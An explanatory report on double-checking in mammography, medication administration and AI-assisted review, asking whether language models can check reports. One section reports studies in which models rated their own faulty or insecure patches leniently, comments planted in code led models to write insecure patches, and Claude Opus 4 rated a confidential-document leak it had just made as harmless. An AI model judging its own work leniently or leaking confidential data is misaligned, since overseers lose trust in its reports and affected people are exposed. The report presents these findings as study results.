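Some of the extra cancers may not have needed finding. Of the invasive cancers that only the second radiologist found, 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first found, and some slow-growing cancers never harm the patient. Coolen and colleagues also can't rule out that the radiologists would have read more carefully without a second reader to catch what they missed, in which case the figures overstate what the second reader adds.

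Arbitration can preserve the gain in cancers found with fewer extra recalls. *Screening mammography*, a study of 54,808 Danish women, reports that the first reader found cancer in 0.68% of the women, the second in 0.63%, and the two together, after a consensus decision, in 0.78%. Consensus decisions led to false alarms for 2.35% of women, compared with 2.85% for the first reader and 2.36% for the second. However, Coolen and colleagues cite studies of another programme with arbitration in which double reading produced no statistically significant increase in cancers found over single reading.

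Two readers can agree on nearly all mammograms and still disagree about many of the women who have cancer, because most women screened don't have cancer and are easy to clear. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, which covers more than 400,000 women in England, found that readers agreed less often about women who had cancer than about women who didn't.

### Whether the second radiologist should see the first decision

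*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used the records of 1.12 million women in England. In about two-thirds of cases, the second reader could see the first reader's decision. When the first reader had recalled a woman, second readers disagreed 33.0% of the time if they could see that decision and 38.6% if they could not. When the first reader had cleared her, seeing the decision made almost no difference to how often second readers disagreed.

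These readers deferred far less than the annotators who saw GPT-4's labels. Training may be one reason, since readers in the English programme must examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year.

Even a small amount of deference can weaken arbitration. At most centres, a woman whom both readers recall skips arbitration, so a second reader who goes along with a false alarm removes the chance to correct it. After arbitration, the programme recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader was blinded to the first reader's decision and 4.16% when not. It found cancer in 0.88% and 0.86%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the first readers, who had no earlier decision to see, also recalled fewer women in the blinded group, so the screening centres must have differed in other ways too.

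Blinding seems to have mattered more in a Dutch programme without arbitration. In an earlier study that Cooper and colleagues describe, the programme found 83% of cancers with blinded reading and 76% without, although blinding also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

### One person judging twice

If a second look is all that matters, the same radiologist could simply read the mammogram again. The psychologists Vul and Pashler tested a general version of this idea. They asked people eight questions with percentages as answers, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. People then unexpectedly had to give a second, different guess, either at once or three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, list the average squared errors:

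| When people guessed again | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At once (255 people) | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Three weeks later (173 people) | 542 | 610 | 447 |

The second guesses were worse than the first, but averaging the two still helped because their errors partly cancelled out. It reduced the error of the first guess by 8% when people guessed again at once and by 18% when they waited three weeks. To see why waiting helps, let E1 and E2 be the average squared errors of the two guesses, and let C be the average of one error multiplied by the other. The squared error of the averaged guess is then

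(E1 + E2 + 2C) / 4

C is large when both guesses are wrong in the same direction. Dividing it by √(E1·E2) gives a number that is 1 if the two errors are always identical and 0 if they are unrelated. From the table, this number is about 0.70 for people who guessed again immediately and 0.55 for those who waited three weeks, so even those who waited largely repeated their own errors.

Steegen and colleagues repeated the experiment under a preregistered plan and confirmed that averaging a person's two estimates helps, whether the second is made immediately or three weeks later. In Fiechter and Kornell's *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within* (2021), people estimated how many asterisks they had just seen. Averaging one person's estimates beat a single estimate, and averaging different people's estimates did better still. After 12 practice rounds with feedback, each person's answers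 were so similar that averaging them no longer helped, but averaging across people still did.

People can also make their second guess from another person's point of view. In *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom*, averaging the two guesses reduced the error for 93 of 150 people in one experiment and 24 of 28 in another. This was still no more accurate than combining the guesses of two people.

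Radiologists vary more than Fiechter and Kornell's trained participants did. In *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022) analysed data from 102 radiologists who read up to 109 mammograms twice, three to nine months apart. The typical radiologist changed about one diagnosis in five. Thirteen physicians who reread 300 images of the lower spine after three months changed 13% of their diagnoses. Litvinova and colleagues suggest that when a person's two readings conflict and there is nothing better to go on, we should keep the one made with more confidence.

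This rule backfires on cases that most experts get wrong, because experts tend to be more confident in the wrong answer to those. Nor does giving the same answer twice show that it is right. In Litvinova and colleagues' model, an expert who has a probability P of reading a case correctly will give two different answers with probability

2P(1 − P)

This is 18% whether P is 0.9 or 0.1, even though at 0.1 nine experts in ten get the case wrong. The model treats all experts as alike, so it can't show what a different person would add.

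In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (2015), Wolf, Krause and colleagues combined different radiologists' readings of mammograms, using rules such as a majority vote. The combined decisions caught more cancers than single radiologists did, and outperformed even the best radiologist. Neither study compared two readings by one radiologist with one reading each by two radiologists. A hospital would need that comparison to decide whether a second person is worth the cost.

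### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. This check resembles the housing analyst's situation more than mammography does, because one of the nurses may have prepared the dose.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses did one for 93.5% of them. Only 36 of the checks (1.0% of the doses) were independent. The rest (92.5% of the doses) were primed, meaning that one nurse shared information that could influence the other.

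Where the rules required a double check, the odds of an error were 11% lower when nurses completed it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the study found no clear benefit. The comparison was imprecise because nurses skipped or didn't finish the check for only 231 doses. Too few checks were independent to tell whether independence would have helped.

Nurses also double-checked 26% of the doses for which a double-check was optional, and these doses had 29% lower odds of an error. They may have concentrated more on checks they chose to make. They may also have made optional checks when they were less rushed, in which case the checks themselves might not explain the difference.

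An older trial did find fewer errors with two nurses. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) gives its results as 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The trial's researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered in practice. At those rates, nurses would have to double-check about 1,160 doses to prevent one error. If each check took 6.4 minutes, the average that Westbrook and colleagues recorded, those checks would take about 124 hours.

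Reviews of the research are no more encouraging. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* covers 13 studies. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only three were of good quality. Of those three, one found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one reported only how often nurses followed the rule.

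Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies to find out why nurses don't always follow the double-check procedure. The reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Some nurses also thought the check was unnecessary. A record of a completed check doesn't show how well the nurses did it. When hospital staff took part in a simulation called *Opioid Room of Horrors*, they typically carried out one of the seven items in a double check.

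Two nurses who do check separately may still each rely on the other to catch errors. This is called diffusion of responsibility, and the drop in effort that can follow is called social loafing. Suppose a nurse working alone finds 70% of errors. Two such nurses would together find 91% if their misses were unrelated. But if each relaxes and finds only 45%, together they will find about 70%, the same as one nurse working alone.

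In Schwappach and colleagues' survey of 274 Swiss oncology nurses, 15% said they sometimes relied too much on the second checker, and 30% said some of their colleagues did. Almost all (95%) found it reassuring that a co-worker would check the dangerous drugs they had prepared. Schwappach and colleagues also describe a study of nurses who had strongly opposed a change to single checks. Eighteen months after the change, they welcomed it and felt more accountable for the medicines they gave.

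A randomised trial from March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, measured both the gain from adding a second nurse and the loss of effort when two nurses check. It paired 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and gave them simulated doses with planted errors, so nobody was checking their own mistakes. Nurses found 66.3% of the errors with single checks and 77.7% with independent double checks. Two nurses would have found about 89% if their misses had been unrelated and each had made the same effort as in a single check.

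Only experienced nurses clearly benefited from double checks. Their detection rate rose from 63.2% with single checks to 82.5%. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, the rate was 73.0% with single checks and 67.0% with double checks, a difference that could be due to chance. These newer nurses found 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. The housing analyst could also check less carefully if they know a colleague will read the report next.

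### AI as one of the readers

Screening programmes tested computers as a replacement for the second reader well before today's AI. *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography* gives the results of a British trial, CADET II. One reader with a computer aid found nearly as many cancers as two readers (7.02 against 7.06 per 1,000 women) but recalled more women (3.9% against 3.4%). Newer systems learn what to look for from large collections of mammograms. They read images, so their results don't show how well a language model would check a report.

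In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to screening with AI, and analysed the results for 105,915 of them. The AI gave each examination a risk score. Two radiologists read each examination with the highest score, and one read each of the rest. For examinations with higher scores, radiologists could also see where the AI had marked something suspicious.

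Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, an increase of 29%. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

Finding more cancers is less useful if the extra ones are harmless, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reports final figures of 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction, but chance could easily explain the difference, since the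 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The result met the trial's own standard, which was to rule out an increase of more than 20%.

The detection rate was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and false alarms were equally rare in both groups. However, the trial changed both how many radiologists read each examination and what they could see, so we can't tell which change led to the higher detection rate. The result may also be unusually favourable. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined the trial with two others and found an average increase of 13% in cancers detected, with a confidence interval from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase.

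Researchers can tell whether AI misses different cancers from people only if the AI reads separately. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two German radiologists read each woman's mammograms without seeing the AI's result. Radiologists then met to discuss every case that either of the two or the AI had flagged. The study covered 15,356 women and counted 115 cancers, each flagged by at least one of the three readers.

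| Who read the mammograms | Share of the 115 cancers found | Women recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One radiologist, on average | 76.5% | 494 |
| AI alone | 88.7% | 424 |
| Two radiologists | 91.3% | 689 |
| One radiologist and AI | 96.5% | 704 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 100% | 838 |

The last figure is 100% by definition, because the study didn't count cancers that all three missed. Two radiologists together missed 8.7% of the cancers, but would have missed about 5.5% if their misses had been unrelated. For a radiologist and the AI, the figures were 3.5% and about 2.7%. The AI's misses therefore seem to overlap less with a radiologist's than another radiologist's do, although the difference could be due to chance.

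The AI found 13 of 14 invasive lobular cancers, while the average radiologist found seven. But the AI missed 13 cancers in total, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive type. This is some evidence that people and models make different errors, which is relevant to programmes choosing a second checker.

### When people overrule the AI

An AI reader can find a cancer but make no difference if people reject the finding. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used the records of 50,000 women at two NHS centres to work out what would have happened if AI had replaced the second reader. They kept the first reader's original decision. For cases that needed arbitration under each centre's rules, 22 readers, working in pairs, decided whether to recall the woman.

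The researchers followed the women for more than three years, so they knew about cancers that doctors found later. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32% of the interval cancers and 34% of those found at the next screening, compared with 15% and 13% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 8% with AI and 6% for each with two human readers, so most of the AI's advantage was gone.

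The arbitrating pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later turned out to have it. Distrust of AI may not explain all of these decisions. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of these women, and in 36 of them the AI hadn't marked the right place. Readers who look where the AI has marked and see nothing wrong have a good reason to overrule it. In another 24 women, though, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else.

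Overruling was usually the right decision. The published rates imply that arbitration removed about 3,900 false alarms from the arm with AI. When later cancers are included in the total, the two arrangements found similar shares, 49.2% with AI and 48.0% with two human readers.

AI halved the number of initial readings people had to do, but raised arbitrations from 3,449 to 5,283. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by about 40% if an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) also warn that replacing the second reader with AI may just move work to arbitration. Using AI to decide which examinations need more readers cut recalls by 11%, with about as many cancers found.

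Hiding the source of some readings makes it easier to test whether radiologists treat an AI's reading differently from a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed first readings of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Each first reading came from either an AI or one of five other radiologists. The researchers randomly chose the source and whether to reveal it. The marks on the images looked the same whether they came from the AI or a radiologist.

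With each breast counted separately, the first reading was wrong 446 times. The second readers corrected 213 of these errors (48%), close to the half that the Swedish statistics office assumed its verifiers would catch. They also changed 68 of 1,314 correct readings to wrong ones.

When the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of correcting it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. The AI's errors may have been easier to spot. Second readers rejected 63% of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about harmless masses.

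The study randomly chose whether to tell second readers the source of the first reading, which gives better evidence about the effect of the label itself. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of the AI's readings when they knew the source and 13.6% when they didn't. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), mainly because this AI raised more false alarms.

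A similar note seems to have deterred few of the GPT-4 annotators. The radiologists, though, had been reading mammograms for three to 18 years, and before they started they received a page on the AI's accuracy and common mistakes. So they had more than the label to help them decide which of the AI's findings to doubt.

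## Whether an AI model can serve as the second checker

An AI that reads mammograms had no part in making them, but a language model that checks the housing report may have written most of it. The analyst could ask the model to check its own draft, give the draft to a different model, or check it personally with a model's help. A model may do well in one of these roles and badly in another.

### A model that rates its own work

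Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether models judge work more leniently when they have just produced it. They had ten models rate work such as patches (proposed changes to a program) for correctness or risk on a scale from 0 to 10. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or the model's. This let the researchers present a patch in three ways:

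- The patch appeared in the user's message in a new conversation, so nothing suggested that the model had written it.
- The model wrote the patch and rated it in the same reply.
- The patch appeared in one of the model's earlier turns, and the user then asked for a rating.

In one test, GPT-5 rated its own patches for programming problems that came with automatic tests, so the researchers knew which patches worked. When the patches were in the user's message, GPT-5 rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when it rated each patch in the same reply that contained it, and to 92% when the patch was in an earlier turn. GPT-5 was more lenient in those two cases, especially toward faulty patches, which made them harder to tell from working ones.

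Some of the effects on safety ratings were large. In one setting, comments planted in the code led models to write insecure patches. Models were five times as likely to approve these patches when the conversation presented them as the model's own work. In a simulation of office email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

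Khullar and colleagues compared ratings of the same work in different formats, which ruled out the possibility that a model rates its own code highly just because it writes the kind of code it considers good. The formats alone don't explain the result either. Even when the conversation presented GPT-5's patches as Claude Sonnet 4's own, Claude ranked working patches above faulty ones 99% of the time. Stating in the user's message who had written a patch made little difference, usually no more than half a point. More reasoning before the rating didn't consistently help.

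A model's bias toward its own work is strongest when it actually wrote the work. When rating the harm in essays they hadn't written, seven of ten models were harsher if the conversation presented the essay as theirs, though some tests with ready-made scenarios did show leniency. Developers who test a checking model only on stored examples may not find out how lenient it is with its own work.

An analyst who types "is this right?" underneath the draft is asking for a rating under the conditions that made models lenient. Pasting the draft into a new conversation avoids this at almost no cost. But a fairer rating doesn't necessarily mean that the model finds more errors. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of its own work, including code and tutorials, with five planted errors in each:

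| How the model reviewed its work | Planted errors found | Comments that matched a planted error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once, in the original conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| A second time, in the original conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| In a new conversation, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| In a new conversation, with only the work | 27.1% | 31.5% |

Song first reported that a review in a new conversation beat a single review in the original one. Song withdrew this claim in an updated version of the paper, because the records of one run could not be verified and the advantage was no longer significant without that run. A review in a new conversation still did better than a second review in the original conversation, where the model could see what it had said the first time.

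Giving the reviewer the original request didn't help it find the planted errors, but none of those errors came from misreading the request. The analyst should probably still include the request, because without it the reviewer can't detect that the analysis gives arrears per tenant when the charity asked for arrears per household.

Models can also be too hard on their own work. In the experiment with 100 maths problems in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, one model rejected 18 of its own 52 right answers. Given a chance to revise those 18, it kept 15 and changed the other three to wrong answers. If it had acted on all 18 rejections, it would have ended up with fewer right answers than with no review. This doesn't contradict the finding about leniency, because the reviewing model seems to have received each solution in a separate request, as it would have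 received someone else's.

### What a different model finds

In the same experiment, a model from another family rejected 56% of the wrong answers and only one of the 52 right ones. Accuracy rose from 52% to 64% after revision. A much weaker model from a third family rejected only two answers, and neither rejection changed the result. A different model is therefore not much use as a checker if it is too weak to assess the work.

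Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gave the same 30 pieces of work to models from other developers. Across several combinations of runs, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the planted errors, while two separate reviews by Claude found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

GPT-5.4 may be a better reviewer than Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found about 52% of the errors. The mixed pair found four percentage points more, but that difference could be due to chance. Models from other developers also raised some false alarms of their own. About 7% of these were claims that a feature or tool didn't exist, perhaps because it was missing from the reviewing model's training data.

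Litvak's test with 100 planted errors compared more systems. Litvak drew up a list of 62 kinds of error in psychology papers and used it to alter ten papers. The first set of errors was so obvious that the models found almost all of them. Litvak then made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information, such as a sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. Nine versions of general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools reviewed the results. These are some of the scores:

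| Reviewer | Planted errors found, of 100 | Comments on the ten papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 with high reasoning (the best) | 71 | 512 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink, a commercial tool | 57 | 305 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3, a commercial tool (the worst) | 30 | 125 |
| All eleven reviewers | 93 | 3,641 |

Running the same model three times didn't uncover any more errors, so the gain from pooling came from using different systems. But finding all 93 errors would mean reading about 364 comments per paper, many of them duplicates. All eleven systems missed the other seven of the 100 errors. If their misses had been unrelated, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, so the misses were not fully independent, although Litvak calls the systems' errors surprisingly uncorrelated.

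Most of GPT-5.5's comments were not about planted errors. Litvak didn't check how many of these were false alarms, and some may have identified real flaws in the original papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) provides some evidence on false alarms, since a panel judged AI reviewers' comments on unaltered papers. For astrophysics papers, the panel found fewer than 9% of comments clearly false for all but two systems. For machine-learning papers, the share was below 10% for six of nine systems and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the other three. Because these are shares of comments, a system that makes more comments can raise more false alarms at the same rate.

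An AI checker's comment can also be true but not worth reading. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues put a reviewing tool online and report in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) that most complaints about its comments concerned false alarms or trivial points. Users still liked comments 1.44 times as often as they disliked them.

Nguyen and colleagues also planted errors in papers from eight fields. Their best system found 71.6% of the errors by having GPT-5.5 review each paper one passage at a time, with a running summary of what came before. When GPT-5.5 reviewed a whole paper at once, it found 59.8%. Six models together found 83.3%.

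Weaker models given only a general request for a review can miss most errors. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers and confirmed that a careful reader could detect each one. Two older open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) found 12.1% of them. Adding one sentence telling the models to cross-check the paper raised this to 22.2%. When the models received only the text, half of their reviews described figures they hadn't seen. An analyst who gets a fluent page of comments on the arrears report therefore can't assume that the model compared the report's tables with its text.

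### How often models make the same errors

The benefit of adding a model depends partly on the correlation between its errors and those of the first checker. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three older models from different developers made forecasts, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Among human forecasters, it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Other studies have measured it on different tasks:

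| Pair of judges | Task | Correlation between errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People and a model (Shi and colleagues) | Judgements relevant to AI safety | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet and Gemini (Shi and colleagues) | Judgements relevant to AI safety | 0.60 |
| Models from the same family (Gorbett and colleagues) | Judging claims true or false | 0.36 |
| Models from different families (Gorbett and colleagues) | Judging claims true or false | 0.26 |
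| Three models, in pairs (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | Forecasting | 0.77 |

The studies' tasks and methods differ too much to compare results between them. Within the study by Shi and colleagues, a model's errors overlapped less with people's than with another model's. Similarly, in the German mammography study, a radiologist seemed to share fewer misses with the AI than with a second radiologist. In Shi and colleagues' study, someone who always picked the right answer when either judge had it would be right on 78% or 79% of the items reserved for testing if choosing between a model and a committee of people, and on 74.9% if choosing between the two models.

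Choosing a model from a different family may gain even less. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models using probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to tell whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, two models from the same family both treated a false claim as true 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for models from different families. With another type, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. An organisation would do better to look for an accurate second model than to pick one mainly because another company made it.

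*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. More accurate models make fewer errors, but when one checks another's work, it may repeat a larger share of the errors that remain.

Taking a vote among several models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but there was no way to tell from a vote which one to trust. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

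Some shared errors are detectable without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims is false. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 out of 100 such pairs, and in six of these they both accept the true claim as well. The check exposes those six. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, and without an answer key that model looks the same as one that is right. The check therefore gives only a minimum count of shared errors, and it works worst for models that rarely contradict themselves.

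### People who check with a model's help

If people and models make different errors, a model's help might make people better checkers. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help, using 35,613 judgements from 416 raters. In one, Claude Sonnet supplied three candidate answers with reasons, in random order and with no indication of its confidence. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the person, who could also edit Gemini's answers.

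Let A be 1 if the model working alone gets an item right and 0 if it gets it wrong, and let H be the same for a committee of three people. The researchers split the committee's accuracy into

q0 = P(H = 1 | A = 0)

q1 = P(H = 1 | A = 1)

The two measures are the committee's accuracy on items the model gets wrong, where a human check can correct an error, and its accuracy on items the model gets right, where copying the model's answer would be enough.

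| Type of help | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the model was wrong | Accuracy when the model was right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | From 62.5% to 61.7% | From 36.7% to 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | From 62.5% to 64.5% | From 36.2% to 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

Gemini's help made people more accurate overall but worse at correcting its mistakes. Because they were right mostly when Gemini was right, they would add little for an organisation that already had Gemini's answers.

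Seeing Sonnet's candidates also left less to gain from combining people's answers with the model's. A perfect rule for choosing between Sonnet and an unassisted committee would be right on 78.0% of all items. With a committee that had seen the candidates, the same rule would be right on about 72.4% (the 65.3% that Sonnet got right, plus the 20.6% of the rest that the committee got right).

One set of items asked whether detailed plans for an AI agent were unsafe. Unassisted committees correctly identified 89.7% of the unsafe plans. This fell to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with smaller questions, but the assisted committees raised fewer false alarms about safe plans.

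Offering alternatives did little to stop people from following the model. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right, people who chose a candidate picked the right one only 11% of the time in one set of items and 16% in another, even though they couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred. Leaving part of the work to people didn't go as planned either. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so most people were reviewing its work.

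Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational because they can't show random assignment. They also tested each kind of help with only one model, so they can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Some of the harm may have come from a poorly equipped assistant, which had no web search on a set of factual questions where candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. But both kinds of help raised accuracy by over 30 points on questions about when to treat groups of people differently. In none of these tests were the raters checking their own work.

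### Showing people the evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind got better results by leaving out the model's conclusion. Their raters checked sentences from Gemini's answers, which they had not helped produce. A fact-checking model judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while majority votes of unassisted people were right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using people's answers for those sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

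The researchers then tried nine kinds of help on the sentences where the model was unsure. They gave each to a different group of raters and compared the results with those of a new unassisted group:

| What raters saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

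Quotations and search results helped when the model was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong (the rise from 61.5% to 64.0% could be due to chance). Adding the model's reasoning and verdicts made people follow it more closely in both cases. A verdict with a confidence score also made people do worse when the model was wrong, even without the reasoning. Neither search results alone nor a debate in which the model argued for two opposite verdicts made a clear difference.

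The evidence may still have been useful because a wrong verdict can come with accurate quotations. For the housing report, the analyst could ask a model to find the entries behind each arrears figure, but not to judge whether the figure is right.

The combined accuracy was 91.3% when people judged the uncertain sentences with this evidence, and 89.3% when they had no help. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold from results on the same sentences, which probably inflates the combined accuracy a little.

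Shi and colleagues set their rules on one group of items and tested them on others. They tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and raters. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using the people alone or the model alone, whichever was better. Such a rule depends on a signal of when the model is likely to be wrong, and the models' stated confidence was only a rough guide. Sonnet was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one about 73% of the time, and Gemini about 68%.

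Even showing raters the quotations stopped helping once they had more practice. In a later round of Jain and colleagues' study, individual raters without help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the sentences where the model was unsure, raters who saw the quotations did no better than those without help, and raters who saw the model's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence did significantly worse.

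## What helps a person who must check alone

The housing analyst may have no colleague to ask and no second model good enough to help. Humphrey's case for letting makers check first suggests that a strict checking method could make up for much of that missing help. Researchers have mostly compared people who use a method with people who don't, which shows whether the method helps but not whether it can replace a colleague.

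### Answering before seeing the model's answer

A checker who has already worked out an answer can compare the model's answer with it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 people in Spain read witness statements from three criminal cases and judge how likely each defendant was to be guilty. Participants also saw an assessment they believed came from an AI. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half gave their judgement before seeing the assessment, and the rest saw it first.

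In the third case, 66% of those who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's wrong assessment. Most of this advantage disappeared when those who had judged first saw the assessment and had to confirm or change their verdict. Only 43% of them were then right, compared with 34% of the other group after confirming or changing theirs, a difference that could be due to chance. Few people adopted the AI's answer outright, but 32 of the 74 who had judged first ended up choosing a "medium" probability of guilt, which was also wrong. An analyst whose own total differs from the model's should go back to the data rather than settle on a figure in between.

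People who judge before seeing the model's assessment are less accurate when the model is right. In the two cases where the assessment was correct, 63% of the people who saw it first judged both cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not yet seen it.

Specialists seem to hold on to their first answers better. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of animals. Eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's flags, and 11 saw the flags from the start. Those who diagnosed first reported 65% of the flagged findings, compared with 71% in the other group, and took no longer. When their diagnosis conflicted with the AI's, they changed it only about 5% of the time. On the findings radiologists agree on most easily, those who diagnosed first were right more often than the other group when the AI was wrong (66% against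 62%), but less often when the AI was right (94% against 96%). Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 90% and 91%.

Forming a judgment before consulting the AI is less useful when the model is very good. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 physicians difficult cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who answered before consulting it scored 82%, and those who could use it from the start scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who started with the AI scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so physicians had little to gain from resisting its influence.

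Judging first is one of several techniques, called cognitive forcing, that make people think before they accept a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people in which three such techniques reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than simple explanations did. The techniques were most helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people in which three forcing techniques did not reduce the influence of AI advice on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

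### Comparing the work with an outside standard

A checker can also compare the work with something independent of it, such as a specification, a test with a known answer or the original data. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) built a tool that proposes an input and an output and asks the programmer whether they match the request before it shows any code. The tool then discards any code inconsistent with the answer.

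Fifteen programmers used the tool on short tasks, each with five AI-written solutions, at most one of which was correct. They hadn't written the prompts, so they were checking a machine's work. They judged the solutions correctly 40% of the time without the tool and 84% with it, and took no longer. Part of the gain may have come from having fewer solutions to read, since the tool usually removed one or two.

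In another version, programmers had to supply the output themselves. They were right 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than without the tool. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, half the programmers answered 3, although the right answer is 0. When the tool proposed 0, everyone accepted it, but Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted a wrong proposal.

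Zietsman (2026) tested what happens when AI reviewers have no outside standard. In each experiment, Zietsman planted one bug in each of five short programs and had AI models review every program five times. For comparison, Zietsman wrote scenarios that stated what each program should do in a particular case, and ran them as automatic tests.

Claude found all the textbook bugs, such as counting one item too few, in every review. The next set of bugs broke conventions in fields such as insurance and finance. At first, comments in the programs stated these conventions, which gave the reviewer a specification to check against, so Zietsman removed the comments. Claude then found three of the bugs in every review and a fourth in four reviews out of five. It never found the fifth, which was in a program that estimated interest rates with a method that is reasonable in general but is not the one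 bond markets use.

A third experiment used new bugs and four AI reviewers:

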